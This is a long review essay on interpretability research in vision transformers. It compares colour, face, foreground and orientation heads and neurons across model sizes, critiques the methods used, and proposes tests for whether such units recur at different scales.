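The colour heads that TextSpan found come from one model, OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) ran TextSpan on six CLIP models: a B/32, a B/16 and an L/14 from each of OpenAI and OpenCLIP.

### Labelled heads in six CLIP models

Madasu and colleagues looked at the heads in the last four blocks of each model. They labelled five heads by hand with what each head's sentences had in common, then had ChatGPT label the rest using these examples. They then calculated two scores. The entanglement score measures how often heads in the same model share a label, and is zero if no two do. The association score is the share of heads for which the researchers judged that at least three sentences fit the label.

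| Model | Training data | Heads in the last four blocks | Entanglement | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | OpenAI | 48 | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| B/16 | OpenAI | 48 | 0.500 | 0.354 |
| L/14 | OpenAI | 64 | 0.359 | 0.453 |
| B/32 | DataComp (OpenCLIP) | 48 | 0.520 | 0.145 |
| B/16 | LAION-2B (OpenCLIP) | 48 | 0.541 | 0.166 |
| L/14 | LAION-2B (OpenCLIP) | 64 | 0.343 | 0.562 |

Madasu and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models are generally easier to interpret. The OpenCLIP scores support this well. B/16 and L/14 were trained on the same dataset, and the share of heads whose sentences fit their label rises from 17% (8 of 48) to 56% (36 of 64). The effect is much weaker in OpenAI's models, where the share is 44% in B/32 (21 of 48) and 45% in L/14 (29 of 64). OpenAI's L/14 does have the lowest entanglement of the three OpenAI models, although the paper's discussion claims the opposite.

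Even the OpenCLIP result may have causes other than model size. The researchers studied the last four blocks of each model, which are a third of ViT-B but only a sixth of ViT-L. If heads become easier to describe towards the output, ViT-L would score higher just because the researchers studied a smaller fraction of it, closer to the output. Comparing the last two blocks of ViT-B with the last four of ViT-L would remove that difference. Entanglement also depends on ChatGPT's word choice, since a model's entanglement score would fall if ChatGPT labelled one head "colors" and a similar one "patterns".

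High entanglement also isn't evidence against recurrence, because having several colour heads would raise a model's entanglement score while making it more certain that the model has at least one.

The two TextSpan studies report colour heads in at least three models. Gandelsman and colleagues found four in OpenCLIP's L/14, in the 22nd and 23rd of its 24 blocks. Madasu and colleagues identify one in the last block of OpenAI's B/16. When they used it to search with a picture of pandas, it returned images with similar colours. In OpenCLIP's B/32, they combined the heads labelled "colors" and searched with a picture of a tiger, and the closest images shared its orange, black and green. They also mention a colour head in layer 21, but the caption of the figure illustrating it gives the model as B/16. A B/16 has only 12 blocks, so this head must belong to one of the L/14 models.

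Labels and a few retrieved pictures suggest that colour heads exist at two model sizes. Where the papers give a block number, all the colour heads are in roughly the last tenth of their model, but both studies labelled only the last four blocks and would have missed any earlier colour heads. Neither study paired a head in one model with a head in another.

The only intervention tested at three model sizes was removing location heads. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* reports that in ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, this improved accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group more than removing random heads did. This is better evidence for a recurring role than labels alone, because removing the heads changed the model's answers in the predicted direction. Neither TextSpan study ran the equivalent experiment on colour heads.

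### Local and global heads

How far away a head attends is easier to compare between models than colour, because it needs no labels. Researchers usually measure it by attention distance:

$$D_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{ij}\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are their positions in the image. Because the distance is an average, it can be the same for a head that mixes near and far attention as for one that attends only at a middle distance. For example, a head that divides its attention equally between patches 16 and 160 pixels away has a distance of 88, the same as a head that attends only to patches 88 pixels away.

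Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used this measure on ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14. After training on JFT-300M, both models had both local and global heads in their lowest blocks and mostly global heads higher up. When trained only on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, the models did not develop local heads in their lowest blocks and performed worse.

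The two sizes therefore had similar depth profiles for attention distance when trained on enough data. This dependence on data complicates comparisons across sizes, because a large model trained on too little data may lack heads that the same architecture would develop with more. Attention distance doesn't capture direction, so it cannot distinguish heads that attend to a fixed neighbour from those that attend to everything nearby.

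### Face, body and background heads in DINO models

Most comparisons across sizes use one trained model per size, so differences due to size are mixed with differences due to chance. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, avoided this by training 36 models on ImageNet. They trained six models at each depth (4, 8 and 12 blocks) with DINO, and another six at each depth with supervised learning. Every model had a width of 384 and six heads per block, so the sizes differed only in depth.

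The study mainly aimed to compare the models with people. Yamamoto and colleagues ran the models on video clips for which earlier studies had recorded viewers' eye movements, and treated the peak of the class token's attention in each head as that head's "gaze". In DINO models, especially those with 12 blocks, these peaks fell in much the same places as adult viewers' gaze, while the supervised models' attention was more scattered.

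To see whether the DINO heads fell into groups, the researchers took the two blocks of each deeper model with the most human-like attention. These were blocks 7 and 8 of the 8-block models and blocks 9 and 10 of the 12-block models, with 144 heads in total. They compared the heads' attention maps on the same video frames and clustered the heads by similarity. A vote among 24 statistical criteria favoured three clusters:

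- 24 heads attended to faces, often the face of the main character.
- 92 heads attended to whole figures, with sharp outlines.
- 28 heads attended to the background.

The clusters kept their roles on photographs of animals, including fish, reptiles and insects. Across all heads, the share of attention on human faces correlated with the share on animal faces at 0.75.

Yamamoto and colleagues compared responses to the same frames, so their evidence is closer to a matching test than the CLIP labels are. But they pooled the 8-block and 12-block models before clustering, so the three clusters do not by themselves show that each depth has all three. The best face head came from an 8-block model, and the 12-block models had a small, separate group of heads with very human-like gaze, so face heads probably formed at both depths. They did not cluster the 4-block models. A stricter test would define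 the clusters using only the 12-block models, then check whether heads from the 8-block models fall into them.

The chosen blocks are also at different relative depths, as they are the last two in the 8-block models but lie between about two-thirds and five-sixths of the way through the 12-block models. If face heads form in both, as seems likely, heads with the same role need not appear at the same relative depths.

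In a side experiment, Yamamoto and colleagues showed the models artificial displays in which one item differed from the others in colour, size, shape or orientation. The face heads attended to the odd item in every case, so a researcher who tested them only with a red item among green ones could easily have mistaken them for colour heads.

### Foreground and background heads

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, found a similar division in the image encoders of models that answer questions about pictures. Some heads concentrated attention on objects and others on the background. To measure how strong this division is, they first add up the attention that each patch $j$ receives from all the patches that can attend to it:

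$$r_h(j) = \sum_i a_{ij}$$

They then take the photograph's outline of its objects and calculate how often a randomly chosen foreground patch receives more attention than a randomly chosen background patch. This probability is called the AUROC. A value of 0.7 means that the head favours the foreground, and 0.3 means that it favours the background equally strongly. Since both count as specialisation, the head's score is

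$$\mathrm{SHS}_h = \max(\mathrm{AUROC}_h,\; 1-\mathrm{AUROC}_h)$$

and the SHS-Index is the average of these scores over images, blocks and heads.

The index runs from 0.5 to 1, but a head with no preference will usually score above 0.5, because taking the larger value makes every chance deviation positive. If an image had 50 foreground and 200 background patches and a head's attention varied independently from patch to patch, the average score would be about 0.54. Real attention maps are smoother, which would raise the chance level further. Taking the larger value also means that a head can score 0.7 while favouring the foreground in one image and the background in the next, although He and colleagues report that heads kept the same preference across their images.

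Objects also tend to be near the centre of a photograph, so a head that always attends to the centre could look like a foreground head. Scoring each attention map against the outline from a different photograph would give a fairer baseline that accounts for both problems.

#### Full attention against windows

He and colleagues used the index to compare two 32-block models trained from random weights with the same data and settings. One had full attention throughout, so every patch could attend to every other. In the other, 28 of the blocks divided the image into separate windows, and patches could attend only within their own window. The index was 0.606 for the first model and 0.577 for the second, and the gap was wider in blocks 9 to 21 (0.623 against 0.576). Specialisation was therefore weaker in the second model but still present, and that model's attention maps showed a grid at the window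 boundaries.

Other changes to the 28 blocks recovered much of the difference. Letting the windows slide along the sequence of patches, instead of dividing it into fixed chunks, raised the index to 0.588. Putting the patches in row order, which made neighbours in the sequence more likely to be neighbours in the picture, raised it to 0.600. He and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

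Versions with a higher index of head specialisation usually performed better on 22 image and video tasks, with a correlation of 0.858 across eight versions. However, the version with the highest index, 0.611, performed worse than the plain full-attention model. The study did not use these results to claim that specialisation causes good performance.

#### Existing models of different sizes

He and colleagues also calculated the index for 16 published models. These are some of them, with the size of the vision transformer rather than of the whole system:

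| Model | Vision transformer | Attention | Index, all blocks | Index, "core" blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 6 billion parameters, 45 blocks | Full | 0.648 | 0.627 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 300 million, 24 blocks | Full | 0.641 | 0.651 |
| InternViT-300M | 300 million, 24 blocks | Full | 0.610 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 400 million | Full | 0.626 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 300 million | Full | 0.624 | 0.639 |
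| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 675 million, 32 blocks | Mostly windows | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 675 million, 32 blocks | Mostly windows | 0.585 | 0.585 |

The two Qwen2.5-VL models differ in size only in their language models, so they do not allow a comparison of vision transformers across sizes. InternVL3.5 does, with vision transformers of 300 million and 6 billion parameters. The larger one has a slightly higher index over all blocks but a lower index over the core blocks. The two InternVL models with 300-million-parameter encoders of the same shape differ by 0.031, more than four times the difference between the two sizes over all blocks. Training seems to affect the index more than size does in this family, but one pair of sizes is not enough to be sure.

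All 11 models with full attention scored higher than all five with windowed attention. But four of those five use the same Qwen2.5-VL encoder design, and the fifth has an encoder with the same dimensions, so they are not five independent examples. The controlled pair is better evidence that windowed attention weakens specialisation.

Two models with a similar index divide foreground from background to a similar degree, but their heads may differ, because the index is an average over all of them. A model with a few very selective heads could have the same index as one in which every head has a slight preference.

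### Losses that make heads specialise by place

Training can also produce specialisation that a model of the same size would not otherwise develop. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, started from the DINOv2 method and a ViT-L/16. In the standard model, the attention of the last block's heads, averaged over many images, fell mostly on the centre. The researchers added two terms to the training loss so that different heads would cover different regions.

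For each training image, Nozawa and colleagues draw a random box and find the five heads, out of 16 in the last block, that attend most to the area inside it. They multiply the outputs of these heads by 16/5 and set the others to zero. One loss trains the student network, which sees the whole image, to reproduce the teacher's output for a crop of the box. For the other loss, they choose the heads that attend most to the area outside the box, and the teacher sees the image with the box masked. A head that consistently attends to one region can help reduce both losses, but the researchers cannot know in advance which region each head will attend to.

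After training with both, the heads covered different parts of the frame. Nozawa and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is higher when attention is more evenly spread. The average entropy of a head fell from 0.884 to 0.749 of its maximum. In an image with 196 patches, that is like attending equally to about 52 patches instead of 106. The entropy of the heads' combined attention barely changed, from 0.927 to 0.917, so each head attended to a smaller area on average, but together they still covered most of the image.

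This shows that specialisation by place depends on the training objective, since both models had the same size, architecture and training images. ImageNet accuracy with a trained linear classifier fell from 82.6% to 81.8%, so the standard model did not need this specialisation for classification. Nozawa and colleagues say the new specialisation adds to the heads' existing preferences for different image content, but they did not test for colour heads.

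They also trained ViT-B and ViT-g models from scratch, so the smaller models couldn't inherit their heads from a larger teacher. The added losses helped models of every size separate objects from backgrounds. On ImageNet-Segmentation, the overlap between the predicted and correct regions rose by 1.0 percentage point in ViT-B, 3.6 in ViT-L and 4.2 in ViT-g. However, the entropy figures and the maps of individual heads are only for ViT-L. Better segmentation in the other sizes is consistent with the same specialisation, but it was measured from the average of all the heads, so it doesn't show what each one does.

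### How to test whether a colour head recurs

None of the studies discussed so far has matched colour heads across S, B, L and larger models and then tested the matches by ablation. Such a test would need models trained independently on the same data, with the same objective and patch size, and preferably several models of each size. DINOv2's released models would not be suitable, because three of the four were distilled from the largest.

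The probe images should be the same for every model. They should vary hue, brightness, object and position independently, so that a head that responds to faces, bright patches or odd items is not mistaken for a colour head. Some should be ordinary photographs. The researcher should choose colour heads using one set of hues and objects and test them on another.

Matching heads takes more care than matching neurons, because a head writes a vector and its coordinates are arbitrary. A researcher can get around this by asking whether two heads treat the same images as similar. Let $Z_a$ be a table with one row per probe image, containing the output of head $a$ in one model, and let $Z_b$ be the same for head $b$ in another. After subtracting each column's mean, their similarity is

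$$s(a,b) = \frac{\lVert Z_a^\top Z_b\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Z_a^\top Z_a\rVert_F\,\lVert Z_b^\top Z_b\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. This measure, called linear centred kernel alignment, runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either head's coordinates leaves it unchanged, and it works even if one head has 64 dimensions and the other 80. For heads that match patches within an image, the researcher should also compare attention maps, because two heads can write similar outputs after attending to different places.

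Every head has a best match in another model, even if it has no real counterpart there, and the best match's similarity score rises as the other model gets larger. Suppose unrelated heads have an average similarity of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest score by chance will be about 0.44 among the 72 heads in a ViT-S and about 0.50 among the 384 in a ViT-L. A fixed similarity threshold would therefore produce more false matches in larger models.

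Shuffling the images in one model's table gives a simple random baseline. A stricter baseline compares the colour head with heads that respond to the same objects but not to their colour, since any two trained models will respond somewhat similarly to the same objects. The researcher also needs to know how well two ViT-B models with different starting weights match. If their colour heads reach a similarity of only 0.6, then 0.58 between a ViT-B and a ViT-L would suggest that size makes little difference. Requiring each head to be the other's best match would make the test more demanding, but it would miss a function that one head performs in the smaller model and several share in the larger one.

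The last step is to ablate the matched heads in every model. Replacing a matched head's output with its average should reduce accuracy more on questions about colour than on questions about shape, and more than removing random heads from the same block does. Other heads may compensate for the loss of one, so removing the colour heads one after another, in order of their score on separate images, would show how many each model relies on. Patching activations from colour images into their grey versions would then test whether the same heads are enough to restore the missing colour.

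## The depth at which colour and orientation selectivity appears, by model size

Researchers can test whether selectivity for colour or orientation changes with depth in the same way across model sizes. They measure the selectivity of each block and compare the models at equal relative depths, which does not require matching individual heads or neurons.

### Labelling the units in every block

*From Colors to Classes* surveyed whole blocks of four vision transformers: a supervised ViT, DINOv2, CLIP and a masked autoencoder (MAE). It used CLIP-Dissect, a method that gives each unit a one-word label. First, CLIP scores how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each of 113,305 probe images. The model under study then processes the same images while the researchers record each unit's activations. Finally, the method chooses the word $c$ with the highest score for unit $k$:

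$$\mathrm{sim}(c, k) = \log \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(c \mid B_k)\,] - \lambda \log p(c)$$

Here $B_k$ is the set of images that activate the unit most, and $p(c)$ is how well the word fits the probe images in general. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises words that fit almost any picture. For example, with $\lambda = 1$, if "photo" has a probability of 0.3 both for the unit's top images and overall, it scores log 1 = 0. If "green" has a probability of 0.2 for the top images and 0.02 overall, it scores log 10 ≈ 2.3 and becomes the unit's label.

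Every unit has a best-matching word, even if no word fits it well. The study therefore kept only units that scored above the average for their layer, which left about 310 to 330 of the 768 units in each block. Because each layer has its own threshold, these similar counts are not evidence that all layers are equally easy to label.

In all four models, colour words were the largest category in the first block and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle blocks, while objects, plants and animals were the most common later. "Green" labelled 19 units in the first block of the supervised ViT, whereas a word in the late blocks usually labelled only one or two. Fine-tuning three of the models to classify blood cells made colour labels more common, so training can change these proportions without any change in model size.

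The labels are weaker evidence than the tests of single colour neurons because CLIP-Dissect never removes the colour from an image, so a unit labelled "green" might respond to the texture of grass. The units are also the 768 outputs that each block's MLP adds to the residual stream, rather than the hidden neurons that other researchers match between models. These outputs share the stream's arbitrary axes, so the fall in colour labels could partly mean that colour aligns less well with those axes in later blocks. All four models are ViT-B with 12 blocks, so the survey cannot show whether the pattern holds at other sizes.

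### Features that people labelled by hand

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream to find features that need not line up with its axes. The autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest entries for each token and set the rest to zero. The researchers examined 200 features per layer in a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, about 6,600 in total, and sorted them by hand into categories such as colour, line, texture, object and position. Colour and line features were most common in early layers and object features in late ones, and the pattern was similar in all three models.

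To check whether features are easier to interpret than neurons, the researchers mixed the two and rated 640 examples per layer without knowing which were which. Sixteen students with no background in the field did the same. Both groups found features more interpretable than neurons in every layer, although ratings were generally lower in the middle layers than at either end.

Early features often respond to only one or two patches, so Kim and colleagues displayed the patches that activated each feature most alongside the whole images. Without the patches, many early features looked meaningless. CLIP-Dissect relies on whole images, so it may favour labels for properties that fill a picture, such as overall colour, over labels for small details, such as a corner.

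Orientation selectivity also appears early. In tests with synthetic curves at different angles, each curve feature in the second layer of the supervised ViT responded to a particular angle, and together the features covered the full range. Gradient estimates of the influence between features linked colour-contrast features in layer 0 to a line feature in layer 1, which contributed to curve features in layers 2 and 3. Colour features can therefore contribute to shape detection as well as represent colour itself.

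Colour also mattered beyond the first few layers. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the most influential features in layers 0 to 5 responded to green. Features for round shapes followed in layer 6, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appeared in layer 9. However, this example is a single image. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* does not compare model sizes either, since its appendix lists all three models as ViT-B.

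### Measuring orientation with gratings

Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, did compare sizes, using orientation instead of colour. IRIS is a set of measures based on experiments in neuroscience, where researchers show animals striped patterns called gratings to find out which orientations a brain cell prefers. Each grating is a wave that fades out away from its centre:

$$G = \underbrace{\cos(2\pi f u + \phi)}_{\text{stripes}} \times \underbrace{e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}}_{\text{fading}}$$

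Here $r$ is a point's distance from the centre, and $u$ is its distance from the centre measured across the stripes, which depends on the grating's orientation $\theta$. The frequency $f$ sets the spacing of the stripes, the phase $\phi$ shifts them sideways, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly they fade. Each model receives 720 gratings, covering every combination of 36 orientations, four phases and five frequencies. Mohan and colleagues record each model's activations at nine relative depths. A relative depth of 0.25, for example, means the fourth block of a 12-block model and the seventh block of a 24-block model.

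#### A score for the whole population

The representational similarity score (RSS) measures whether a layer represents gratings with similar orientations in similar ways. The researchers average the patch tokens into one vector $a_i$ for each grating, then calculate two distances for every pair of gratings:

$$D^{\text{act}}_{ij} = 1 - \frac{a_i \cdot a_j}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a_j\rVert}, \qquad D^{\text{orient}}_{ij} = \frac{\left|\angle e^{\,i2(\theta_i - \theta_j)}\right|}{\pi}$$

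The first is the cosine distance between the activations. The second is the difference in orientation, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The $i$ before the 2 in the exponent is the imaginary unit. The formula doubles the angle because a grating has the same orientation after half a turn, so gratings at 5° and 175° are 10° apart and have a distance of 0.11. The RSS is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of distances.

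For gratings at 0°, 30° and 90°, the orientation distances are 0.33 between the first and second, 0.67 between the second and third, and 1 between the first and third. If the activation distances for the same pairs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the RSS is 1. It would also be 1 if they were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, because correlation doesn't depend on overall scale.

The gratings also vary in frequency and phase, so the RSS falls if a layer separates wide stripes from narrow ones more strongly than it separates orientations. A layer with a low score can therefore still encode orientation. Mohan and colleagues trained a linear regression to recover orientation from the same averaged activations, and it explained over 95% of the variance in every model and layer they tested, including layers where the RSS had fallen.

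#### Scores for single units

For single units, IRIS uses the orientation selectivity index (OSI). The researchers average a unit's response over the patches, combine the four phases by taking the root mean square, and use the frequency at which the unit is most selective. They then subtract the unit's lowest response from the others to get $\tilde r(\theta_k)$ for each orientation:

$$\mathrm{OSI} = \frac{\left|\sum_k \tilde r(\theta_k)\, e^{\,i2\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k \tilde r(\theta_k)}$$

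Each response acts as an arrow whose length is the size of the response and whose angle is twice the orientation. If the unit responds about equally to all orientations, the arrows nearly cancel and the index is near 0. If it responds to only one orientation, the index is 1. For responses of 3, 1, 0 and 1 at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, the arrows for 45° and 135° cancel, leaving 3 out of a total of 5, so the index is 0.6.

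Responses of 103, 101, 100 and 101 would also give an index of 0.6, because subtracting the minimum removes the constant 100. The index can therefore be high for a unit whose response barely changes with orientation.

A unit counts as selective if its p-value in a permutation test is below 0.05. The researchers shuffle the orientation labels at each of the five frequencies, calculate the index for each and keep the highest, as they do with the real data. Repeating this many times shows how high the index would be by chance. If 19 of 999 shuffles matched or exceeded the real index, the p-value would be (1 + 19)/(1 + 999) = 0.02. The share of all units that are selective is the orientation recruitment score (ORS).

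The test rejects most accidental patterns, but a weak preference can still pass. A response that varies smoothly but only slightly with orientation can pass because shuffling destroys the smooth pattern. Even if no unit had a real preference, we would expect about 5% to pass.

Mohan and colleagues mainly calculate the ORS on sparse autoencoder features, using a dictionary of 2,048 features for every model and block. That is more than five times the width of a ViT-S but only 1.6 times the width of a standard ViT-H, so a difference in the ORS between model sizes could come from the dictionary's relative size. They compare model sizes using the RSS, which doesn't require choosing units.

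### Orientation in five model families

In models of size L, the RSS usually rose in the early layers and then fell, but the depth at which this happened depended on the training objective. The RSS stayed high to a relative depth of about 0.6 in DINOv2, but had collapsed by 0.1 in AIMv2, a family of Apple models trained to predict image patches and text in sequence. In the MAE, it was still rising at the last layer.

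Mohan and colleagues then compared models of different sizes within five families, from about 22 million to over 1 billion parameters. *Multimodal Autoregressive Pre-training of Large Vision Encoders* (Fini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024) gives the widths of the AIMv2 models. The other models have the standard widths, except DINOv2's ViT-g.

| Family | Training | Sizes | Blocks | Width | RSS curves across sizes |
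|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | Images with captions | B, L, H | 12, 24, 32 | 768, 1,024, 1,280 | Nearly coincide |
| DeiT III | Labels | S, B, L | 12, 12, 24 | 384, 768, 1,024 | Nearly coincide |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation | S, B, L, g | 12, 12, 24, 40 | 384, 768, 1,024, 1,536 | Nearly coincide |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | B, L, H | 12, 24, 32 | 768, 1,024, 1,280 | Nearly coincide |
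| AIMv2 | Predicting patches and text | L, H, 1B | 24, 24, 24 | 1,024, 1,536, 2,048 | Change greatly |

In four families, the RSS depends on relative depth and hardly at all on the number of blocks. If orientation dominates the representation a third of the way through the small model, it also dominates about a third of the way through the large one. The OpenCLIP models that agree include two ViT-B models with different patch sizes, 16 and 32 pixels.

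The agreement is good evidence for a shared depth profile, but each size is represented by only one trained model, and nine depths are too few to reveal a small shift in the peak. DINOv2 is weaker evidence than the other families because its smaller models were distilled from its largest.

In a separate experiment, Mohan and colleagues fine-tuned models on nine visual tasks, each time adapting every block from a chosen depth onwards and freezing the earlier ones. In the ViT-S and ViT-L of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the best starting depth was about a quarter of the way through, where the RSS also peaked. This suggests that a researcher could use the small model's result to choose a starting depth for the large one.

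### Whether extra width changes the code

Mohan and colleagues attribute the AIMv2 exception to its fixed depth. Larger AIMv2 models are wider but still have 24 blocks, while the other families add blocks as they grow. The researchers suggest that extra depth preserves what a model represents at a given relative depth, whereas extra width changes it.

Their table of models contains evidence against this. ViT-S and ViT-B both have 12 blocks, but ViT-B is twice as wide. AIMv2-1B is also twice as wide as AIMv2-L, with the same number of blocks. If width alone changed the code, the S and B curves should differ in DeiT III and DINOv2, but they nearly coincide. Distillation from the same teacher might explain the agreement in DINOv2, but the curves also agree in DeiT III, which is a supervised family.

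Width relative to depth doesn't explain the exception well either. Width divided by the number of blocks is 32 for ViT-S and 64 for ViT-B, a larger difference than between AIMv2-L (43) and AIMv2-H (64). Only AIMv2-1B, at 85, is outside the range of the other families. Relative width might start to matter at that point, but one model isn't enough to establish a threshold.

The claim about depth is also untested, because none of the five families has models that differ in number of blocks but share the same width. ViT-L has twice as many blocks as ViT-B but is also a third wider. The results show only that increasing depth and width together leaves the RSS curve almost unchanged.

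AIMv2 differs from the other families in its training and layer design as well as its shape. Fini and colleagues trained it to predict image patches and caption text one after another, with a mask that limits which patches can attend to which. It also uses SwiGLU layers, a different kind of normalisation and its own mixture of training data. All of these are the same in every AIMv2 size, so none of them alone can explain why the curve changes with size, but they could make a model more sensitive to width than it would be under another objective.

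During training, AIMv2's image encoder passes its output to a decoder, which makes the predictions. The relative width of the two changes with model size. The decoder has 12 layers and a width of 1,024 at every size, so it is as wide as the encoder in AIMv2-L but only half as wide in AIMv2-1B. A wider encoder might do some of the work that the decoder does in the smaller model, so orientation could be represented in different layers as the models get larger. The larger models may also be less fully trained. Fini and colleagues found that large AIMv2 models did worse than small ones when the compute budget was low, although the released models all had a long training run of 12 billion image-text pairs.

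AIMv2 also has a 3B version, 3,072 wide with the same 24 blocks, which Mohan and colleagues left out. If width is responsible, the 3B curve should differ from AIMv2-L's at least as much as the 1B curve does. A proper test would require training models at every combination of two widths and two depths, with the same data and objective and several sets of random starting weights. Repeating it with AIMv2's objective and with supervised learning would show whether width has an effect in general or only in AIMv2.

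### From orientation to single units and colour

Two models can have the same RSS curve without having any matching units. The RSS depends only on distances between whole activation vectors, so rotating those vectors leaves it unchanged. One model could have a few hundred sharply tuned neurons in a layer while the other has thousands of weakly tuned ones. Mohan and colleagues measured MLP neurons in only one model, OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, which they followed through training. Its early layers became selective for orientation soon after training began, while its deep layers gradually lost their selectivity.

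IRIS does not cover colour, which Mohan and colleagues leave to future work. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, provide some of the missing evidence. They tested 11 vision transformers on 330 standard colour samples, using a method similar to the RSS. Their reference is a model of human colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people. It gives each colour a degree of membership in 86 overlapping categories, so a reddish orange can be partly red and partly orange. The score is the rank correlation between distances in this model and distances in the vision transformer. These are the scores for the final embeddings of the four families with both a base and a large model, with the colours shown on shaded spheres:

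| Family | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.667 | 0.673 |
| DINOv2 | 0.576 | 0.548 |
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 0.563 | 0.533 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 0.560 | 0.457 |

Igali and Shamoi also calculated the score at every layer, averaging over the tokens. All the models had some of the human colour structure in early layers. This is partly expected, because a patch token starts as a linear function of the patch's colour values, and similar colours have similar values. The researchers corrected for this similarity in a separate analysis of the final embeddings, but not in the layer scores.

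Colour selectivity scores then declined with depth in DINOv2 and the models trained with captions, but persisted to the output in both MAE models. Mohan and colleagues found the same difference for orientation, which suggests that learning to fill in missing pixels preserves both properties regardless of model size.

The supervised models are the exception. In ViT-L, the score dropped sharply in the middle layers and stayed low, while in ViT-B it fell and then partly recovered. These two models have the same patch size and training dataset, so colour's depth profile can differ between model sizes. The amount of data may be part of the reason. Igali and Shamoi's supervised models were trained only on ImageNet-1k, and Raghu and colleagues found that large ViTs trained on so few images did not develop local heads in their lowest blocks. With only one model of each size, the difference could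 also be due to chance.

The MAE results seem to conflict with *From Colors to Classes*, which found almost no colour labels in the last block of an MAE of the same size, but both findings can hold because CLIP-Dissect gives each unit only one word. A unit that responds to both red and brickwork might be labelled "brick" and not count as a colour unit, even though its activation still varies with colour. The share of colour-labelled units can therefore fall to almost nothing while the layer as a whole still arranges colours much as people do.

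## Matching single neurons between models as they grow

Researchers also correlate the activations of individual neurons in two models, patch by patch on the same images, because depth profiles cannot show whether the models have any neurons in common. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), by Amil Dravid, Yossi Gandelsman and others, did this for eight vision models and called the matched neurons "Rosetta neurons".

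Three of the eight models were GANs, networks that turn random numbers into pictures. The other five, which analyse pictures, were three convolutional networks (a ResNet50 trained on labels, one trained with DINO and one from CLIP) and two vision transformers of size B, one trained with DINO and the other with MAE. A GAN cannot take a photograph as input, so the researchers recorded its activations while it generated 1,600 pictures, then passed the pictures through the other models. They correlated the activation maps and kept a pair of units if each was among the other's five closest matches. If a GAN unit had a partner in all five of the other models, they treated it as a concept that all the models shared.

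This usually produced about 50 concepts. For ImageNet's "tench" class, which shows a fish and often the person holding it, the shared concepts included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, contours, shading and skin tone. In another set of pictures, one match could have been for either hats or the colour red. To find out which, the researchers searched for new inputs that made the GAN reproduce the same activation map, and the resulting pictures suggested it was red. This match is the clearest published example of a colour unit with partners in other models.

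The method did not work on diffusion models, the main alternative to GANs, and it could pick up misleading correlations. For example, in a picture of a dog with its mouth closed, two matched units responded where the tongue would normally be. The researchers also drew up separate lists of concepts for narrow sets of pictures, such as one ImageNet class or a collection of horses, so two units that match on pictures of fish may not match on photographs in general.

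### Pairing neurons in larger models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid and colleagues used a stricter version of the method to study how the number of matches changes with model size. They replaced the GANs with diffusion models that generate a picture in one step. Most diffusion models start from noise and clean it up over many steps, and the 2023 paper suggested that the noisy picture at each step may influence the result more than any single unit does. A one-step model avoids that problem, which may be why the matching now works.

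Each diffusion model generates 50,000 pictures, spread evenly over ImageNet's classes, and an image encoder such as OpenCLIP then processes them. The researchers leave out the class token and resample the smaller activation maps to fit the larger grid. If that grid is 16 by 16, each neuron has 256 values per picture, or 12.8 million in total. The similarity of neuron $u$ in one model and neuron $v$ in the other is the Pearson correlation of these values:

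$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,t}\frac{m^u_t(x_i)-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{m^v_t(x_i)-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

Here $m^u_t(x_i)$ is the activation of $u$ at position $t$ in picture $x_i$, $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are its mean and standard deviation, and $n$ is the number of values. The measure ignores differences in scale, so a neuron with activations of 0, 1 and 3 has a correlation of 1 with a neuron whose activations at the same positions are 10, 12 and 16.

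A pair counts as a match only if each neuron is the other's closest partner. Suppose $u$ correlates most strongly with $v$, at 0.6, but $v$ has a correlation of 0.7 with another neuron. Then $u$ and $v$ do not match. If four neurons in the second model share the function of one neuron in the first, the rule finds at most one match. The rule also sets no minimum correlation, so two weakly correlated neurons can still match if neither has a closer partner.

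### How the number of matches grows

Dravid and colleagues used encoders from three families, with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They paired each encoder with a diffusion model of similar size:

| Diffusion model | OpenCLIP | DINOv2 | Pixio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMF DiT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/14 | ViT-B/16 |
| pMF DiT-L/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-L/16 |
| pMF DiT-H/16 | ViT-H/14 | ViT-g/14 | ViT-H/16 |
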